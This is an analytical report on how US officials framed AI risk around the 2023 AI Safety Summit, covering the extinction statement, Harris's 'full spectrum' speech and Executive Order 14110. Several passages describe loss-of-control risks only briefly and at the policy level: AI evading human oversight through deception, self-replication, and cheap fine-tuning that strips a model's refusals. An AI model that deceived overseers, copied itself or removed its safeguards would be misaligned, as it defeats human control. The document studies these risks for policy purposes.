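# The United States and the "full spectrum" of AI risk at the 2023 AI Safety Summit

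## The extinction warning, the summit and three possible American answers

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, an estate north-west of London used by British codebreakers in the Second World War. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris. In a speech in London, she argued that governments must deal with the "full spectrum of AI risk", which included threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and vulnerable groups. Two days before the speech, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies that covered both kinds of threat.

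Five months before the summit, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had warned that AI might drive humanity extinct and asked governments to treat that danger as a priority. American officials could accept this claim, dilute it or contest it. These answers can be hard to tell apart because an official can give any of them in nearly the same words.

Harris gave the speech on 1 November, the summit's first day, during the opening discussions at Bletchley Park. She attended the summit on 2 November. Some accounts wrongly date the speech to the day before the summit.

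### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the heads of three leading AI companies among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities, but no leader of Meta did. The web page for the *Statement on AI Risk* lists one member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, among the leading signatories.

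The sentence was short by design. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted 22 words and more than 350 signatures. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told him that the organisers had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. They wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter demanding a six-month pause in the development of the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. The heads of those laboratories did sign the later sentence, perhaps because it made no specific demands. For the same reason, a government could endorse it without committing to a law, a budget or a treaty.

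The signatories also did not ask anyone to ignore present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, denied benefits, sexual deepfakes and disinformation. The organisers introduced the Statement by mentioning the "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" that people were discussing, a phrase similar to the one Harris later used. They said that experts found it hard to speak about the most severe of these risks and that the Statement would help them do so. Hendrycks wrote on the day of publication, as CNN (2023) reported, that societies could manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

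The Statement added the argument that AI deserves priority alongside nuclear war because it could end humanity. In this report, the "extinction frame" means presenting AI in this way.

### A summit on misuse and loss of control

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 and promoted it on a visit to the White House days after the Statement appeared. The emphasis on extreme risks was new for British policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The committee also proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, on the ethical use of AI. In July 2022 the government was still asking regulators to concentrate on high risks and pass over "hypothetical" ones. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at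 the end of that year unsettled this policy. Sunak took up the convening role that the Lords had wanted for Britain, but his summit emphasized extreme risks instead of ethical use.

According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said shortly before the summit that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies. Critics suspected that Sunak also wanted to attract technology companies to a weak economy and regain some of the influence Britain had lost by leaving the European Union. These motives are compatible, and White's explanation matches the official papers.

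The UK government set out the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public. Around 100 people would discuss "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and concentrate on two categories of risk. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI to cause it, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that escape or resist human direction. The government acknowledged that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were also risks, but held that they were better addressed through existing international processes and each country's domestic policy.

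British officials nevertheless defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of physical, psychological or economic harms from AI to individuals, groups, organisations, nations or the whole world. An American official who insisted that safety includes harm to a single person would therefore be disagreeing mainly with the British agenda, since the British definition already included such harm.

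The word "extinction" does not appear in the introduction. A large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could kill many people but not end humanity, so a government could work hard on misuse without treating AI as an extinction risk. Loss of control is closer to an extinction risk, though a system can escape human control and do only limited damage.

The papers around the summit also varied. A discussion paper that the UK government published for delegates, with a note that it did not represent government policy, covered social harms alongside misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 programme* lists sessions on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control among the first day's roundtables.

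### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak went further than the scope document in a speech at the Royal Society in London, the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He began with chemical and biological weapons, moved on to terrorism and crime, and ended with the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He connected this danger with superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, and quoted the Statement on AI Risk. But he also told the audience that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk "right now", and that some experts thought it would never materialise.

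He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious if the danger materialised, however unlikely that was. Many of the largest developers were also warning of it, which he said gave political leaders a responsibility to take it seriously.

Most of the measures that followed were meant to find out more about the risks. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He said he would push for a first international statement on the nature of the risks and propose a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He added that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

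Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, objected to this approach. According to ITPro Today, he told reporters that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then do nothing about it. That is too harsh, because setting up a public institute to test models is a response to the risk. Still, Sunak, who did more than any other head of government to put extinction on the diplomatic agenda, called it improbable and proposed no binding limit on developers. The American position looks different when compared with his actual policy rather than with the Statement alone.

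### Frames, security and the thing to be saved

In the sociology of social movements, a frame is an account of what a problem is, what causes it and what people should do about it. The sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow, who developed the idea, studied how movements build frames and how opponents answer them. The extinction frame, for example, groups AI with nuclear weapons, while another frame might group it with faulty consumer products. A counterframe is a rival account meant to change what the audience thinks the problem is. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, offered one before the summit when she told reporters that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation.

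In a 1998 book on security, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitization, a more drastic kind of framing that presents an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter for students, gives the example of François Hollande, the French president who declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 that France was at war and imposed a state of emergency. The referent object is whatever the speaker presents as under threat and in need of protection, such as France in Hollande's case or an endangered species in a conservationist's. If the audience rejects the threat or the measures, the speaker has only attempted securitization.

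Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, extended the theory above the level of the state to macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be saved is humanity or another very large group. One example is the 1940s attempt to place atomic energy under international control for the sake of everyone's survival. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, examined that case, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI in his doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action for humanity, and he found that the main cause was rivalry between great powers. When they fear each other more than the common danger, they put national security first.

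His finding is a reason to check the referent object, the thing to be protected, in every American text. An official who calls AI-designed pathogens a danger to US national security repeats part of the extinction warning but changes the referent object from humanity to the United States. The resulting policy may still protect everyone. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the example of a state that, for its own security, makes its developers limit what their models can do in biology. This also lowers the risk for other states.

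The same two authors analysed 25 statements, reports and articles by American officials, experts and media. They found that Biden's executive order mostly used the language of risk management, with national security as the referent object. They class the Statement on AI Risk as threat-based macrosecuritization, the kind that justifies exceptional measures. That classification seems too strong. The signatories named humanity and invoked nuclear war, but they asked for priority and proposed no exceptional measure. In the 1998 theory, exceptional measures are the purpose of securitization.

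### How to tell acceptance, dilution and contestation apart

**Acceptance** requires officials to name humanity as threatened, give that threat priority, and match their words with measures. It is easy to check whether a text names humanity as threatened. Priority can be judged by whether the danger to humanity leads an agenda, whether it has its own institution or budget, and whether officials rank it with pandemics and nuclear war.

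How much the measures must achieve is debatable. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the month before the summit, sets a very demanding standard. Even an "adequate" outcome required everyone at the summit to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk. They also had to agree in principle that governments must limit the further scaling of AI, and that developers must prove very advanced systems safe before building or deploying them. The paper rates voluntary measures that do not address extinction as "insufficient". The Statement supports a lower bar, since its signatories asked only that reducing the risk be a priority. On that reading, a government accepts the extinction frame if it imposes binding rules on developers, or spends heavily, because of the danger to humanity. A duty to report test results would be modest evidence of this, and a power to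 stop the release of a dangerous model would be strong evidence.

**Dilution** means that officials keep the vocabulary of the warning but lower its meaning or its rank. They lower its meaning if they call harms "existential" that could not end humanity, and its rank if they list extinction among other risks and give it no more money or urgency than the rest. A long list proves little by itself, because Hendrycks also wanted societies to manage many risks together. The evidence must show that officials gave the danger to humanity a weaker meaning or a lower rank than it had in the Statement, in Sunak's speech, or in their own earlier remarks.

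**Contestation** means openly disputing the extinction threat, its priority or the definition of safety. An official may call extinction speculative, argue that present harms deserve equal or earlier attention, or refuse to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes. The official must make a claim that a defender of the extinction frame would reject. A minister who talks only about deepfakes has not done so, and may have no opinion on extinction or may leave the subject to a colleague. Saying that AI already harms people is not enough either, since the organisers of the Statement agreed with that, but saying that those harms should come first does count as contestation.

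A government can do more than one of these things at once. A president, a vice president and a commerce secretary address different audiences, and agencies write rules that none of the three has described in a speech. A single statement may also fit two categories. An official who calls the ruin of one person's life existential both gives the word a smaller meaning (dilution) and disputes which dangers deserve it (contestation). An agency that tests models for signs that they would resist human control does part of what the signatories wanted, even if no official speaks of extinction.

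## How Washington spoke about AI risk before the summit, October 2022 to October 2023

The Biden administration set out its view of AI risk in two documents, in October 2022 and January 2023, before the Statement on AI Risk appeared and before Sunak proposed a summit. They dealt largely with harm to the people on whom companies and agencies use AI. When reporters began to ask in 2023 whether AI might end humanity, officials often drew on these documents in their answers.

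### The Blueprint and the Risk Management Framework

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, announced in October 2021 that it would set out the rights people should have when they deal with data-driven technology. It published the result, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Blueprint begins with problems it describes as well documented: systems for patient care had proved unsafe, ineffective or biased, and algorithms for hiring and credit had reproduced old inequities or added new discrimination. In a launch post with the same title, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote that the aim was to protect "the rights of the American public".

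The Blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human who can take over from the machine. OSTP meant them as guidance for any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights or opportunities. This test depends on how a system could affect people, not on how advanced it is, so an old scoring program that denies loans meets it as easily as a chatbot does. None of the principles deals with a system that escapes its developers' control.

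The Blueprint was voluntary guidance, but it set demanding standards for companies that chose to follow it. One passage, quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), calls for "proactive and continuous measures" against algorithmic discrimination, including assessments of fairness while a system is being designed.

The second document was the AI Risk Management Framework, issued on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Organisations could use it voluntarily. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the method as four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk.

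NIST defined risk by how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. It wrote that the harm could fall on "individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment, and the planet", a list at least as wide as the one Harris used in London nine months later. An event that is very unlikely but would kill everyone fits NIST's definition, and Sunak reasoned in much the same way in October. NIST also advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying any system that presented catastrophic risks until they could manage those risks. The Framework was therefore broad enough to include the danger described in the extinction warning, but NIST gave that danger no priority over others. NIST is now revising the text because the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

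### The first questions about extinction

Extinction came up in the White House briefing room at the end of March 2023, two months before the Statement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had just published the open letter demanding a six-month pause. Its signatories wanted laboratories to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and wanted governments to do much more to oversee AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium.

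Peter Doocy of Fox News read Yudkowsky's prediction that without such a pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, chuckled and told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something", then said that the administration understood the letter's concern and had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). The Blueprint is useful to people whom algorithms have turned down for jobs, but it does not discuss the danger Doocy had asked about. Jean-Pierre also did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

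Biden discussed AI risk when he met his council of science advisers on 4 April. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*). In his opening remarks, he spoke about Americans' rights and safety, privacy, bias and disinformation (*Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023). He compared AI with social media, which he said had harmed young people's mental health because it lacked safeguards.

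Biden repeated the comparison with social media in June and July. The comparison frames AI as a consumer technology that lawmakers might regulate too late, and it suggests the usual remedies of privacy law and product safety. The signatories of the Statement compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests very different remedies. At least one senior American official had already used the nuclear comparison by then. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Jen Easterly, head of the federal cybersecurity agency, calling AI "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century". "The most powerful weapons of the last century were nuclear weapons," she said, but she added that governments had controlled them and had no incentive to use them. Easterly was worried about who controls a dangerous technology. She ranked AI as high as the signatories did, but did not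 predict that it would end humanity.

### Harris meets the company heads

On 4 May Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. A senior official had briefed reporters anonymously the evening before, and the transcript, the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), contains the fullest account of the administration's thinking that spring. The official said that the meeting would deal with risks in "current and near-term AI development". A reporter asked about the ways in which AI could "go haywire", and she answered with five categories of risk:

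- safety and security, from self-driving cars to cyberattacks
- civil rights, such as bias in housing or employment decisions
- privacy, such as real-time surveillance
- trust in democracy, such as deepfakes
- jobs and the economy, such as automation in fields that people had thought immune

Extinction was not on the list, although the first category could have included it. The official also argued for starting with existing problems, saying that reducing present harms would provide "the basis for effective responses" to the "much more powerful technologies" of the future.

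That is plausible for some measures, such as outside testing, which can uncover discrimination in a hiring program and also show that a model would help someone build a weapon. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a company could remove all bias from its hiring software and learn nothing about whether a later system would resist being switched off.

The measures the official announced followed the same order of priorities. The government would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes and write rules for its own agencies' use of AI. Several companies would let thousands of people look for faults in their models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and judge the results against the Blueprint and the NIST Framework.

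In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that AI could "dramatically increase threats to safety and security", infringe civil rights and privacy, and weaken faith in democracy. She connected these risks with her work as attorney general of California, protecting older people from online scammers and women and girls from harassment, and with her part, as a senator, in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. She told the executives that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at the meeting, and their heads, Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction warning 26 days later.

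### What the White House said about the Statement

On 30 May, the day the Statement appeared, a reporter asked whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and pandemics. The exchange is near the end of the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Jean-Pierre answered that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities. She mentioned the meeting with the company heads and the companies' duty to make products safe before release, then said she would "let the public read that letter". She attributed the letter to "Elon Musk and CEOs", probably thinking of the pause letter, which Musk had signed.

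Her answer was close to a message Biden had posted on the day of the May meeting, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*: "to seize its opportunities, we must first mitigate its risks." She used a prepared line about AI in general to answer a question about extinction. She did not accept the extinction framing, but she did not contest it either, since she said nothing a signatory would have rejected.

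John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, was more forthcoming at the next day's White House briefing. Asked whether the council took the warning seriously, he said that it had taken "both the promise and the challenges" of AI seriously since Biden took office, as had the president and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. He ended by saying, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." He seemed to accept the warning, though it is unclear what "this" meant, because in the sentence before he had spoken of promises, perils, threats and challenges together. He did not say that humanity was under threat, rank AI with nuclear weapons or announce any measure in response to the Statement.

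### Biden on AI "getting out of hand"

Biden came closer to the signatories' concern than either spokesperson. On 1 June, Biden (2023) told graduates in *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* that he had met eight leading AI scientists in his office. "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," he said. He added that AI was an incredible opportunity and that there was "a lot to deal with". Biden was referring to loss of control, or at least to the condition that makes people fear it, but he attributed the worry to the scientists and did not say whether he shared it. A moment earlier he had called climate change an "existential threat".

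A week later Biden met Sunak at the White House. Sunak told the press that the pioneers of AI had warned "about the scale of the challenge", and that he and Biden had agreed to work together on AI safety, including with other countries. In *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) said that the architects of the technology were "very concerned about it getting out of hand" and that some of them wondered "whether a machine will be able to begin to think for itself". He admitted that this sounded like science fiction. He said that AI could do "great damage if it's not controlled", and that he was looking to Britain to lead a group of nations that autumn in working out how to deal with it.

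Biden therefore supported the summit five months before it opened, and he talked about control when he did so. The only remedy he named was watermarks, which are hidden or visible marks that identify material made by AI. These help against deepfakes but do nothing to stop a system that escapes human direction. Near the end of the news conference he called global warming the "single most consequential threat to humanity". This does not contradict the signatories, who had not asked anyone to put AI first, but it does mean that Biden publicly ranked global warming above AI as a threat to humanity.

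By 20 June Biden had returned to his usual list of risks. At a meeting with AI experts in San Francisco, he spoke of risks "to our society, to our economy, and our national security" (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The risks he named were now to the United States. He also announced that Harris would meet civil rights and consumer groups the following month.

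### Civil rights leaders and company commitments in July

Harris held that meeting on 12 July. Her ten guests included the heads of the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American trade unions), the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and AARP (which represents older Americans). *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023), one journalist's notes for the whole press corps, records that she spoke about racial bias and misinformation. She also rejected as a "false choice" the idea that the country must either advance AI or protect consumers. Her more technical remarks attracted some mockery. The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris explains AI at meeting* (2023) quoted her as calling AI "kind of a fancy thing" and explaining that "the machine is taught".

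The guests described older people whom scammers had targeted with AI, women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers were timing them. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), all of them wanted AI policy to centre on the rights of workers, consumers and communities, and they agreed with officials that safeguards in line with the Blueprint were needed. The readout is the government's own summary and includes no bill, budget or deadline that any guest may have proposed.

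It is harder to establish what people worried about catastrophe asked of the White House. The pause letter was addressed primarily to laboratories, and the Statement made no specific demand of any government. Biden did not say what his eight scientists had recommended. Altman and Amodei met Harris in May, but they came as heads of companies that the administration wanted to hold responsible for their products. Many experts supported the warning of catastrophe, but apart from a pause, there was little agreement about what should follow from it. The civil rights groups, by contrast, had a clear request and an existing government document to build on.

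Some of their concerns nevertheless appeared in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House on 21 July. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined in September.

On security, the companies promised to test their models before release, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. On social harms, they promised to give users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' limits, and research bias, discrimination and privacy.

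The division is not exact, because the companies also agreed to test for bias. More surprisingly, the list of things to test for included a model's ability to copy itself, a loss-of-control concern that had not appeared in the Blueprint or in the official's five categories in May. Meta accepted the same list, though none of its leaders had signed the Statement.

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and mentioned social media again, according to a transcript by Rev (2023). Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) later credited Harris's May meeting with the commitments of all 15 companies, although only four of them had attended.

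### "Existential to whom?"

Harris's best-known question about AI, "existential to whom?", is difficult to date. The word "existential" does not appear in her statement in May, in Gaynor's notes or in the readout of the July meeting. The earliest documented use found so far is in a background note that her office sent to reporters on 1 November 2023, less than half an hour before she began her speech in London. Bilbassy-Charters (2023) passed the note on to the rest of the press in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. In the note, an unnamed White House official wrote that Harris had "often asked" the question when speaking about AI, and explained that catastrophic risks were existential to humanity, while harms that people already suffer "can feel existential to individuals".

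If Harris had often asked the question, she must have done so before that day, perhaps in private meetings or in remarks that nobody transcribed. The note is evidence that her staff considered the question characteristic of her, but it does not show when she first asked it or whether she thought of it herself.

The official listed it with similar questions about whose biases programmers write into the code, whose interests AI serves, and who suffers the harms most acutely. Such questions suit discussions of what AI had done to particular groups of people, as in the Blueprint and the July meeting, better than discussions of extinction, which would affect everyone.

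When the White House announced Harris's trip in October 2023, it listed the causes she would promote: human, civil, labour and consumer rights, privacy, democratic international rules, a place for civil society in AI policy, and accountability for companies. The announcement did not mention catastrophic risk, even though the summit focused almost entirely on it.

One of the questions in the note was "Who has been at the table?" Harris's office had already helped to get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley Park, where the organisers' guest list seemed likely to favour industry, a person familiar with the effort told ITPro Today. Those expected included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had attended the July meeting, and Alondra Nelson, who had launched the Blueprint.

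## What Executive Order 14110 did about each kind of risk

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies he directs. It can exercise powers that Congress has granted, but it cannot create new ones or spend money that Congress has not approved. This order fills 36 pages of the government's official journal. Pirate Wires, a publication that ridiculed Biden's AI policy as too cautious, cited a Brookings Institution finding that it was the longest executive order ever issued.

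### The harms and principles at the beginning

In the opening section of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He warned that careless use could worsen discrimination, fraud and disinformation, take away people's jobs or their say at work, reduce competition and endanger national security. Most of these are present harms or economic problems, and he listed national security last.

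Biden then listed eight principles. AI must be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy and civil liberties, manage its own use of AI, and lead other countries on AI. Under safety, he named biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers", and included labels to help Americans recognise AI-made content. In the civil rights principle, which has the sharpest wording, he promised that the administration would not tolerate the use of AI against people who already lack equal opportunity, and mentioned the Blueprint and the NIST Framework as steps to build on.

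The order describes the risks of AI as threats to Americans, particular groups of Americans, and the nation, but never to humanity as a whole. The words "existential", "extinction" and "catastrophic" do not appear in it. Biden came closest to a wider view in the principle on international leadership, where he looked forward to AI that benefits "the whole world".

The absence of "catastrophic" is a little surprising, because NIST had used the word in January in the Framework that Biden now told agencies to extend. Sunak had also quoted the extinction warning four days before the signing. The order does not use the language of extinction, but its drafters did include one of the dangers that make people fear extinction, so its vocabulary alone does not establish its purpose.

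### Which models the order treated as dangerous

That danger appears in section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model". Developers train such a model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no labels from people. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of such a risk:

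- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

Weapons and cyberattacks are cases of misuse. The evasion of human control is most naturally read as loss of control, although the wording could also cover a person who uses a model to hide from regulators. Both readings go beyond the Blueprint.

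A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people using the dangerous abilities. Paul Scharre explained why in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), notes for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. He wrote that training a large model could cost tens of millions of dollars, while a few hundred dollars of further training could stop it from refusing dangerous requests. He called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" at the time, but added that the best models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities.

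The definition ties each danger to the security, economy or health of the United States, so a model would not have to threaten human extinction to qualify. One that could cripple the banking system would also qualify. Biden therefore brought loss of control into American policy as a national security problem.

### What developers had to tell the government

Biden based the order's best-known measure, Section 4.2(a), on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He invoked the Act to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This wording presents AI as a product the country needs in steady supply, which is the Act's usual concern, and makes safety part of that purpose.

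The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from every company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intention to develop one. The companies would describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded those weights. They would also report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and explain how they had addressed any problems found.

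NIST had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until then, the reports had to include any tests a company had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last is a loss-of-control risk, because a model that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to switch off. Leading companies had already promised in July to test for much the same abilities and to share information. The order made sharing information a legal duty for companies above its thresholds.

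The reporting duty had two gaps. First, it covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report. Even the permanent version refers to reporting results without plainly ordering anyone to run the tests. Second, as Scharre pointed out, the order left open what would happen if officials judged a company's precautions inadequate, and companies did not need approval before releasing a model. Officials could not have used this section to block a model's release even if the company reported that the model had copied itself in a test.

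These reports could also have covered present harms. The order defines red-teaming to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so NIST could have written guidance under which companies would report both racial bias and outputs that help people make bombs.

### The computing thresholds

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will have the abilities that section 3(k) describes. Biden therefore set temporary thresholds based on computing power and told the secretary of commerce to replace and update them. The thresholds are measured in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

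The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

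The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. If a cluster exactly at the threshold ran at its theoretical maximum, it would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real clusters spend much of their time moving data and waiting. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, assumed a typical utilisation of 30 per cent, which lengthens the run to about 39 days. He estimated that such a cluster would need around 50,000 of the best chips then available. The biological threshold is tiny by comparison: the same cluster at full speed would pass it in 1,000 seconds, less than 17 minutes.

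Officials said they had chosen a threshold of 10^26 operations to catch future systems and leave out existing ones. According to leaked information that Scharre cited, OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its best model at the time, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. He estimated that the computing power used in large models doubled roughly every ten months. At that rate it would grow fivefold in about 23 months, so the duty would have applied to the leading companies fairly soon.

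Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A company that used 10^26 operations to train a harmless model would have to report it, while a smaller model that could plan a cyberattack would not have to be reported until the secretary changed the rule. The much lower threshold for biological models partly corrects this. Fist defended the lower threshold by arguing that specialised biological models were a fairly clear way to cause great harm in the near term, and he cited a paper in which researchers ran an AI system for finding medicines in reverse.

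### Cloud customers, DNA orders and fake images

The rest of Section 4 deals with other ways AI could cause harm. Foreign developers often rent computing power from American cloud companies, which had at least 70 per cent of the world market by Fist's estimate. Biden told the secretary of commerce to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make foreign resellers verify their customers' identities, and cut off any that did not pass on the same information.

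Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president special powers during a declared national emergency. He relied on the emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, rather than declaring a new one over AI. Fist noticed that a foreign customer could avoid a report under the interim rule by training the same model for longer on a smaller cluster, because the rule applied only if both the model and the cluster were above their thresholds.

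The order covered biological weapons in the most detail. Amodei of Anthropic had told the Senate in July that AI might greatly accelerate work on such weapons within two or three years. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how to regulate the models concerned. He also had the Pentagon commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

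The order also addressed the step between designing a dangerous organism and making one. About four fifths of the companies that sell made-to-order DNA already screened orders in some way, according to Bill Drexel of CNAS. The White House was to write a framework for better screening, and federal agencies that fund life sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This would put pressure on suppliers through their customers rather than through regulators, and it would reduce the danger from engineered pathogens whether or not AI had helped to design them.

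Section 4 also covers harms to individuals. Biden asked for a report on how to label and detect AI-made content, and on how to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Sexual deepfakes and nuclear weapons both appear in this section, which is titled "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology", so American officials could cite a presidential order when they argued that safety covered both.

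### Workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and federal use

Sections 6 to 10 cover most of the subjects that civil rights and labour leaders had raised with Harris in July. On work, Biden asked for a report on AI's effects on the labour market and another on whether federal programmes could support people who lost their jobs to AI. The Department of Labor was to publish best practices for employers and make clear that those who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work.

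Section 7, on civil rights, required the attorney general to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days and to report within a year on AI in criminal justice. The report would cover sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime prediction, prison management and forensic analysis, and would recommend safeguards and "appropriate use limits". Two departments also had to issue guidance, one on hiring by federal contractors and the other on tenant screening.

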